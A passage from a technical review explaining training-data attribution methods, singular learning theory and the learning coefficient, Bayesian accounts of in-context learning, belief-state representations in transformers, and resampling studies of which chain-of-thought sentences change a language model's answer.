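A neural network's likelihoods do not have such a convenient form. Nickl and colleagues rely on the Bayesian learning rule, a result by Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue that describes many training algorithms as repeated Bayesian updates. At each step, the algorithm holds an approximate posterior over the weights with parameters λ, and replaces each example's likelihood with a simpler one of the convenient form. The parameters of that simpler likelihood come from the natural gradient g, a gradient rescaled to suit the shape of the distribution. Removing a set M of examples then changes λ by approximately

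λ without M − λ ≈ ρ × Σ gⱼ(λ)

where the sum runs over the examples in M and ρ is the learning rate. This is the memory-perturbation equation.

If the approximate posterior is a bell curve around the current weights, removing example i changes the weights by roughly S⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example and S describes how narrow the curve is. This is in effect a training step on the example in reverse. The training algorithm determines S. For Newton's method, S is the Hessian, and at a minimum of the loss the equation reproduces the classical influence function. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the estimate is just the gradient. For Adam, it is the gradient divided by the running scale that Adam keeps for each weight.

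The equation also shows what makes an example influential. When example i is removed, the model's prediction for that same example changes by about

slope × variance × error

Here the error is the prediction minus the label, the variance measures how uncertain the model's raw output is, and the slope converts a change in raw output into a change in probability. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that an image shows a cat, but the label is "not a cat". The error is 0.9 and the slope is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a variance of 0.5, deleting the image would raise the probability by about 0.04. If the label had been "cat", the error would have been −0.1, and deleting the image would have lowered the probability by only 0.0045. The most influential examples are therefore those the model gets wrong and is unsure about.

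Since the equation does not require a minimum, researchers can apply it throughout training. For the coin, the effect of deleting the first head is 0.17 after one toss, 0.08 after two, 0.10 after three and 0.07 after four. The effect rises after the third toss, a tail, because the first head is then one of only two heads offsetting it. The series measures how much the model depends on the first head at each stage, not just at the end of training, and is not a history of the updates. For a neural network these measurements are only approximate, since earlier training on the example has already shaped the current weights.

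Nickl and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on three image sets, containing handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. They removed one image at a time and retrained the model, doing this for 1,000 images in each of the first two sets and 100 in the third. The estimates roughly preserved the true ranking of the images' effects. Most images had almost no effect, and the few with large effects often looked ambiguous or mislabelled. In a separate experiment that followed the estimates during training, sensitivity became concentrated in a shrinking fraction of the images.

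This test was easier than it sounds, partly because retraining started from the finished weights, so the new network began with everything the old one had learned from the deleted image. The researchers also measured each image's effect on the prediction for that same image. Explaining a prediction for a new input requires knowing a training image's effect on other inputs, which is usually smaller.

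The researchers also estimated the loss each training image would have if it were left out of training, then added up these estimates. The total closely followed the loss on unseen test images, even during training. However, the total can be accurate even when the individual estimates are not, because their errors can cancel. For the version used during training, they also chose one setting from four candidates because it predicted test performance well.

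### Influence as a covariance

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider a whole distribution over weights, in which a setting w has probability proportional to exp(−total loss). They then ask how the average of φ over this distribution changes when example i gains importance. The answer is

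Bayesian influence of example i on φ = −Cov( ℓᵢ(w), φ(w) )

Giving an example more importance makes settings with a high loss on it less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on the test input, the average loss on the test input falls. The calculation doesn't require a unique solution, so flat directions don't cause division by zero.

If we draw many values of θ from the coin's posterior and record the tail's loss, −ln(1 − θ), for each, θ and the loss rise together with a covariance of 0.111. The tail's influence on the predicted chance of heads is therefore −0.111, compared with a true leave-one-out effect of −0.133. The covariance is exact for a tiny change in the tail's importance, so the remaining error again comes from extrapolating to a full deletion.

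A neural network has far too many possible settings to sample them all, so Kreer and colleagues stay close to the trained weights:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a gradient step on a random batch of training data, with an additional pull back towards w* and some random noise.
3. Record the loss on every training example and test input of interest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for hundreds or thousands of draws, then compute the covariances.

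Researchers also use this kind of local sampling to estimate a network's learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The strength of the pull plays the same role as damping, and to a first approximation the local covariance equals the damped influence function.

The pull and the weight given to the data help define the distribution, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them. In their main test against retraining, Kreer and colleagues weighted the data as if there were 200 images instead of 47,500, so the sampled distribution was much flatter than the posterior Bayes' rule gives. This may not matter for ranking the examples, but it makes the absolute size of a score hard to interpret.

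For that test, they trained a network of about two million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then retrained it from scratch 100 times on random subsets and predicted each new network's losses by adding up the influences of the images in its subset. The score is the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. Over five repetitions of the whole experiment, Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula, and both did better than two methods that need less computation. Bayesian influence was slightly ahead on smaller subsets and slightly behind on larger ones, and EK-FAC was about five times faster.

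The scores also varied substantially between repetitions that differed only in random seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

Two methods that score equally well can give opposite explanations. For a picture of a lemon, Bayesian influence indicated that training images of oranges helped the network, while EK-FAC indicated that they hurt it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

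### When the noise is larger than the effect

Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, because they begin with different random weights or see the examples in a different order. The leave-one-out effect therefore also varies from run to run, so Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat this effect as a random variable in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small image classifiers ten times with each example and ten times without it, and kept the last five versions of the network from every run. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero.

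| Training data | What varied between runs | Average p-value of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 handwritten digits | Initial weights | 0.331 |
| 150 handwritten digits | Order of the examples | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs | Initial weights | 0.692 |
| 500 photographs | Order of the examples | 0.487 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an average effect at least this large if the real effect were zero, and researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05. Only the digit network with fixed initial weights had an average p-value below 0.05. Larger models were noisier. Adding a third layer to the digit network raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370, and using a vision transformer, a larger type of network, raised it to 0.786.

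These figures describe true effects measured by retraining, so a better approximation would not remove the problem. If an image's true effect on a prediction changes sign from run to run, the claim that the network made the prediction because of that image applies, at best, to one run.

However, the test may overstate the noise. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, well below the observed 0.692. This is probably because each set of initial weights was used to train both with and without the image, while the noise estimate also compares runs that started from different weights. Comparing only matched runs might reveal smaller effects. The training sets were also tiny, although a single example would normally have even less effect in a large one.

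The approximate methods also failed in the digit experiment with varying initial weights, where no method's average scores correlated with the average true effects. The scores agreed much better with the effect of taking one more training step on the image, which is close to what the repaired influence function measures. This probably explains much of the contrast with the good results of Nickl and colleagues, who used the finished weights as their starting point. A method that compares only the direction of the gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on the same digits, against 0.331 for the true effect. Nguyen and colleagues consider this method overconfident because its scores were stable while the true effect was not.

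They advise relying on attribution only for pairs of examples whose effect is large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. The approximate methods were better at indicating which pairs were noisy than at estimating the effects, so these methods might help find the stable pairs.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Suppose that without a certain example the loss on a test input is 0.5 in every run, and that with it the loss is 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the rest. The example changes the loss by 0.4 in every run but leaves the average unchanged. They also derive influence functions from this approach, as a limiting case of differentiating through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss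 has a single minimum.

Bayesian influence functions fit the same scheme, since they predict a change in an average over many possible networks. But the local version samples only networks close to one trained network, so it leaves out the variation from different initial weights, which was the larger source of noise in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

Another response is to remove many examples at once, as in the CIFAR-10 test, so that the effect is large enough to detect. But this explains only the effect of the group, which, as with the three heads, need not equal the sum of its members' effects.

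### Tracing a language model's training data

People most want such explanations for language models, but these are also the hardest models to test against retraining. Kreer and colleagues ran such a test on Pythia-14M, a very small model with 14 million weights. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time on a random half of a set of Wikipedia texts, and predicted its losses on other texts.

| Method | Average rank correlation | Standard deviation |
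|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Bayesian influence came last at 0.110, even with the best settings found in a wide search. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. The more important result may be that no method did well, and that the Hessian approximation in EK-FAC barely improved on comparing gradients.

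On the largest Pythia models tested, Bayesian influence was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of texts. It could also measure the influence of single words, and it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links are plausible, but the method's accuracy was not tested at that size because retraining would have taken too much compute.

Because retraining takes so much compute, researchers often test whether a method can find documents already known to support a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes these retrieval tests from tests that predict the outputs of retrained models. The two kinds of test can disagree when documents repeat each other. If a thousand web pages state the same fact, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, like either copy of the duplicated X-ray, but a retrieval test would count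 every page as correct. The paper reports that redundant and distracting documents both lower the performance of attribution methods.

A method may also score documents highly for the wrong reason. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly check whether high-scoring documents had the property that mattered for the model's behaviour. If someone asks where a model learned to give cautious medical advice, documents might score highly because they mention the same drug as the advice, whether or not they are cautious.

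The most practical test is to change the training data and see whether the model changes as predicted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. It compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses, and follows the effects through fine-tuning. Rewriting differs from the intervention that influence functions describe because it changes what the model learns from an example, not only how much the example counts.

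Attribution has been proposed as a way to decide how much to pay the owners of training data, so the choice of method could affect what they receive. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a person acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods contradict it. A company facing a demand for payment could report the lowest of several scores, and the owner of the data would find it hard to show that the score was wrong without retraining the model.

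## Explaining learning as a shift between competing solutions

Tracing a prediction to single training examples does little to explain the sudden changes that researchers often see during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one such change in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In in-context learning, a language model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The paper measures this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a text than the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats, a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training.

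Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning, offers an explanation for such jumps. It treats learning as a competition between solutions, each a region of weights where the network behaves in roughly the same way. More data can move most of the posterior probability from one region to another.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Bayes' rule gives every setting of the weights a posterior probability, and adding these up over a region gives the posterior probability of that solution. The region's free energy is the negative logarithm of this total, apart from a constant that is the same for all regions. For a large number of examples n, it is approximately

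free energy = n × L + λ × ln n

where L is the average loss at the best weights in the region and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's effective complexity. The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability, and the difference between two free energies is the log-odds of one solution against the other.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.090 and a coefficient of 50.

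| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 | Simple |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 | Complex |

Each example adds 0.010 on average to the log-odds of the complex solution, while the penalty for complexity subtracts 45 × ln n, where n is the number of examples. The penalty is larger at first, but the evidence overtakes it because a logarithm grows slowly. Although each example adds little, the switch is abrupt. Near 48,600 examples, the posterior probability of the complex solution rises from 1% to 99% within about 1,000 examples. The formula omits smaller terms, including the prior. A prior that made the simple solution 100 times as probable as the complex one would delay the switch by about 500 examples.

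The coefficient depends on how many settings of the weights are nearly as good as the best one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it using the volume of weights near a minimum that have a loss within a small tolerance ε of the lowest value. In the simplest case, this volume is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂², the volume is the area of a disc, which is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. The earlier two-layer network also has two weights, but its good weights form a band along the curve ab = 6 with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

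The logarithm in the free energy comes from the volume of weights that the data cannot rule out. With n examples, the data can rule out weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The remaining volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ ln n. When n doubles, a solution with λ = 5 keeps 1/32 of its volume, while one with λ = 50 keeps less than a trillionth.

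If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. The complex solution above is therefore as complex as an ordinary statistical model with 100 weights, even if the network has millions. The flat directions that made the Hessian impossible to invert keep λ low.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues sample weights around the trained ones, with the same kind of local sampling as Bayesian influence functions. The estimate is

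λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

With 48,600 examples, the first factor is about 4,500. If small changes to the weights raise the loss by 0.0011 on average, the estimate is about 5, and if they raise it by 0.011, the estimate is about 50. A solution is complex, in this sense, if few changes to its weights leave the loss nearly the same.

The estimate can differ between networks with nearly the same training loss. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated coefficient fell and its accuracy on new images rose, although most of the training losses had dropped to nearly zero. The estimates were also accurate for simplified networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true coefficients are known from theory.

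The absolute values of the estimates are less dependable elsewhere. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes the method as valid for ranking solutions by complexity but notes that the correct value can be hard to obtain. If the sampler's steps are too large, it can move from the solution under study to a better one. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole network and 147 ± 2 for one of its blocks. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

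### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000, learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. The researchers smoothed each curve of estimates and divided each run into five stages, with a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure.

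| Model | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of tokens and begins to use their positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Develops attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Develops induction heads and in-context learning |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
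| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Becomes less accurate on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation step fall to zero |

An attention head is a component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Together with heads that attend to the previous token, induction heads form a circuit for in-context learning that other researchers had already identified, so the stages in the language model match a known mechanism.

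However, the coefficient only indicated when to look for this mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues found the circuit itself with measurements designed for the purpose. They also chose where to look after drawing the boundaries, and enough measurements would probably reveal some change in almost any long interval of training. Reassuringly, runs with other random seeds had similar boundaries, and the researchers report no significant change in the fifth stage of either model. They describe the evidence as preliminary and leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure or merely accompany them.

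Some of the stages also don't fit the worked example, in which the model shifts to a solution with a lower loss but a higher coefficient. The coefficient fell while the language model was developing its previous-token heads, and during the regression model's third and fourth stages. A fall in the coefficient at the same loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

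### From a posterior to a training run

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, which ordinary training does not compute. A posterior compares all regions of weights, however far apart they are. Gradient training follows a single path, so it can remain at the simple solution long after the complex one has become more probable, or never reach the complex one. Also, the n in the formula is the number of examples, each of which Bayes' rule counts once, whereas training steps may reuse the same example many times. The figure of 48,600 examples therefore does not predict the step at which a network would switch to the complex solution.

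*Math for AI safety* (2026) says that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but argues that the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient training is smaller than it appears, citing Khan and Rue's Bayesian learning rule. The rule describes individual training steps and does not show that a whole run visits regions in order of free energy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in gradient training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) avoids part of the problem by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model. This makes the local measurements well defined, but does not explain why training moved from one neighbourhood to the next.

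The difference between the two kinds of learning is clear in grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this as a competition between two solutions with similar training losses. If the losses are equal, only the coefficients matter, and the simpler solution, which has the lower coefficient, is more probable for any number of examples. With coefficients of 5 and 50 and 1,000 examples, the log-odds in its favour are 311. A Bayesian learner would therefore give the memorising solution almost no probability, yet the network adopts it first, so the delay must come from the training algorithm. The paper reports that the estimated coefficient tracks the onset of generalisation, which supports the view that two solutions are competing.

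Other researchers explain the stages of learning without a posterior. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that learn to predict a token from several preceding ones. Solutions that use fewer of these tokens are points where the gradient almost vanishes, so training slows down near them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces a transformer to a formula with a few parameters. The formula's loss surface has a flat region where training starts, then a steep drop, then a second flat region, which matches the plateaus and sudden drop in the transformer's loss during training.

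These accounts come closer to describing a mechanism, since they identify what slows changes in the weights and what ends the slowdown. But each requires a detailed analysis of one simple task. Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient without understanding how a network works, which makes it more useful for finding stages of learning than for explaining them.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

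A trained language model also seems to learn within a single prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

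P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each example in a prompt provides evidence about the concept. But prompts do not look like ordinary documents, which rarely jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, and these unnatural joins between examples could favour the wrong concept. If each example is 20 times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each join favours the rival by a factor of at most 5, the odds still rise at least fourfold with every example. Odds that start even would exceed 1,000 to 1 after five examples. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, if the evidence outweighs the distortion from the joins in this way.

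The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly. Any system that had done so would make these predictions, whether it represented concepts internally or stored an enormous table, so the result doesn't show how a model produces them. In experiments on an artificial dataset, larger models also learned better from their prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory doesn't explain this difference, because if only the fit to the training text mattered, the models should have performed about equally well.

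### When models memorise and when they generalise

A model can also be Bayesian about the wrong set of possibilities. Suppose all of a model's training sequences came from two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with 0.8. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two predictors that could result. A memorising predictor allows only for the tasks seen in training, here the two coins, while a generalising predictor allows for the whole distribution the tasks came from, for instance coins of every possible bias.

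The memorising predictor works better than the generalising predictor on the training tasks but fails on new ones. If the prompt contains three heads and one tail, the memorising predictor assigns the 0.8 coin a posterior of 0.94 and predicts heads with a probability of 0.76. The generalising predictor uses the earlier formula, (h + 1) / (n + 2), and predicts 0.67. If a new coin with a bias of 0.6 lands heads 60 times in 100, the memorising predictor assigns the 0.8 coin a posterior close to 1 and predicts 0.80, while the generalising predictor predicts 0.598.

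Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on memorising is a posterior probability that changes during training:

log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × loss gap − complexity gap

Here N is the number of training steps, and the loss gap is how much better memorising does on the training tasks. The researchers measure complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The researchers have to fit three numbers to the transformer's behaviour: α, γ and an exponent that determines how heavily complexity counts.

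The formula explains why a network may first generalise and later memorise. The complexity gap dominates early in training, and the loss gap overtakes it if training continues long enough. More tasks delay the change disproportionately. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the number of steps needed. With very many tasks, the two predictors become nearly identical, so the loss gap shrinks and the change may never happen.

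Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on transformers that learned to predict draws from urns, do linear regression or classify items. They fitted the three numbers using some combinations of training time and task variety, then predicted the outputs for others. Across 72 such comparisons, the average R² for regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the average agreement for classification was 0.92. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalties were lower. The predicted timing was less accurate late in training, when the last two observed changes from generalising to memorising departed from the prediction.

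Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain the same change with the free energy formula and check their explanation by estimating the learning coefficient. Wurgaft and colleagues note that this approach gives a similar trade-off but only qualitative predictions. Their own measure of complexity gives quantitative ones, but they concede that compressed file size may be a poor measure of how complex a solution is for a transformer.

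The account predicts a network's behaviour without access to its weights. This is its main achievement, but it also limits the account as an explanation, because a good fit does not show that the network contains two predictors and a mechanism that adjusts their mix. The account also covers only prompts drawn from the training tasks, and only tasks for which two predictors were enough.

Some earlier researchers called the generalising predictor "non-Bayesian" because it is not the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under a different prior, so one should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This reply could make the claim empty, since a suitable prior can be found afterwards for many kinds of behaviour. Their version avoids this problem because the same three fitted numbers also predict behaviour in conditions that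 were not used in the fit.

### Belief states inside transformers

If a transformer does something like Bayesian inference, its posterior might be visible in its activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this posterior in networks trained on tokens generated by hidden Markov models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and update it with Bayes' rule after every token.

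In the simplest illustration, a source repeats a pattern of 0, 1, and a random digit that is 0 or 1. An observer who has seen no tokens gives each position in the pattern a probability of 1/3. After the tokens "0, 1", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token has a 1/2 chance of being 0. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. An optimal predictor must therefore keep track of more than the probabilities for the next token.

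Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other processes and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. The belief states of one process, Mess3, form a fractal, which the map recovered from 64-dimensional activations. The map still recovered the fractal when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to activations paired with the wrong belief states, its output collapsed to a point, so the map had not simply imposed the fractal shape.

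The second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This information could be read only from several layers together.

These results, unlike those of Wurgaft and colleagues, concern what happens inside the network, but they don't yet establish a mechanism. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. A linear representation of the belief states isn't strictly necessary either, since a hand-built transformer solves the second task without one. The sources Shai and colleagues used had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

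*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to general-purpose language models. When Qwen3.5-9B read sequences from hidden Markov models in its prompt, linear maps could recover the belief states from its activations on held-out text, and did so better than they recovered random or shuffled belief states. Except for Mess3, the activations also revealed more about the belief states than the correct next-token probabilities did. The model had not been trained specifically on these sequences, so such representations can appear without a special training set.

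The sequences were still artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a network that can track belief states in a toy language does not necessarily do so in natural language, and proposes hiding a known variable in more ordinary text.

Changing a model's activations is a better test of how it works than reading them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that when language models infer the mean and spread of a distribution from a prompt, the inferred beliefs lie on curved surfaces among the activations. Moving the activations in a straight line can unintentionally change other aspects of the belief, while changes that follow the surface preserve the intended belief better. This suggests that the representations affect the output, but it does not identify the steps by which the network updates them.

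### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test the predictions themselves. Suppose a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior has seen three heads and one tail, and predicts heads with a probability of 2/3. If it imagines the next toss before predicting the one after, its prediction rises to 5/7 after heads and falls to 4/7 after tails. The average is

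2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

Imagined data contain no new information, so on average they should not change the prediction. This is the martingale property, and it must hold for any Bayesian learner that treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Falck and colleagues had language models continue sequences of coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve or short patient records. When the models saw 50 tosses and generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. They departed from that range more often when they generated 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5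 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian learner's would.

The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than those on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each toss has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on short sequences. Training to follow instructions may also have worsened the predictions, since the largest GPT-3 model did better on the coin tosses than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old.

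Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The result is convincing for a learner who treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but a Bayesian with other assumptions could fail the same test. For example, someone who suspects that a coin will soon be swapped for a two-headed one should think heads more likely on the 100th toss than on the next. Language models learn from text in which order usually matters, so they may well carry over such expectations. The failure still matters if a drug company uses a model to fill in the missing patients of a trial, one of Falck and colleagues' examples, because the order of the patients is irrelevant there.

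Passing the test would not prove much either. A learner that always moves a tenth of the way towards the latest toss goes from 2/3 to 0.7 after heads and to 0.6 after tails, which again gives an expected value of 2/3. But it ends at 0.63 after heads then tails, and at 0.64 after tails then heads. Because the order matters, the learner is not Bayesian in the required sense.

Transformers can come much closer to Bayesian inference when researchers train them for it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and others in which such transformers often matched standard methods for sampling from a posterior. *Position* (2025) found that networks trained for Bayesian prediction still became slightly too certain during the first few imagined observations, then stabilised.

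More recent tests are stricter about what counts as Bayesian. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) argues that a good average loss is not enough, and changes the data source to test other behavior that the same posterior implies. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) uses tasks whose posteriors can be computed exactly to test whether a transformer assigns the right probability to whole classes of hypotheses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the exchangeability assumption and examines only the model's own successive answers to a question. The probabilities of those answers should not drift on average as the model conditions on its earlier answers.

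## Which written steps change a language model's answer

Many language models write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they give an answer. A written step may have had no effect on the answer, even though the chain looks like an explanation. The model could have reached the answer first and then written steps that lead up to it. By contrast, every step of a factor argument is backed by a probability table.

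We can test this by treating the chain as one sample from a distribution. A model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to many different chains:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, chain)

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Nobody can list them all, but researchers can fix the first part of a chain, let the model continue from there many times and count the answers. Comparing the counts with and without a particular step shows how much the step matters.

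### Replacing one sentence

Suppose that researchers keep a chain up to and including a certain sentence, and 80% of the continuations end in answer A. They then go back to just before the sentence and let the model write something else. When the new sentence has a different meaning, only 30% of the continuations end in A. If all the others end in B, the KL divergence between the two distributions is

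0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.53 nats

A divergence of zero would mean that the sentence made no difference. The order of the distributions matters slightly, and swapping them gives 0.58.

The comparison has to exclude replacements that mean the same thing as the original sentence. Suppose the original is "Let me convert this to decimal", and 60 of 100 replacements are paraphrases of it, which also lead to A 80% of the time. The other 40 lead to A 30% of the time. Including the paraphrases raises A's share among the replacements from 30% to 60% and lowers the divergence from 0.53 to 0.09. The sentence would then look unimportant only because the model was likely to write something equivalent anyway.

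Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, nevertheless include the paraphrases, because they want to measure how much a step changes the model's existing chance of giving an answer. They define the advantage of a step as the probability of the answer after the step minus the average probability before it. In this example, the original step has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, while a replacement with a different meaning has an advantage of −0.30. These advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the model writes each kind of sentence, as the martingale test would require. This is true here for any model, because the probabilities are frequencies among its own continuations.

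A necessary step can have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues point out that a strong model evaluating a logical formula may reach the right answer from any point in its chain. Calculating one part of the formula then has no advantage, even though a mistake there could have made the answer wrong.

They also object that the KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change and counts changes among irrelevant answers. Suppose A keeps its 80% share when researchers replace a sentence, but B's share falls from 19% to 1% and C's rises from 1% to 19%. The divergence is again 0.53, although the sentence had no effect on A's probability.

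### Plans and second thoughts

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the KL divergence, with paraphrases excluded, to study R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that reasons at length. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and they generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

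Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model backtracked, mattered more on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results. But calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the chain after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately.

One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the methods disagree. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal. Making the model answer immediately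 at that point would not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. But once it had chosen this approach, it was likely to go on to do the calculation.

The same continuations show how one sentence affects the probability of another. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, calculating a difference of 89 made the model 24 percentage points more likely to write "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That remark raised the probability of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 points. The chain still ended in a wrong answer, so a step can have a large effect on the text that follows without improving the result.

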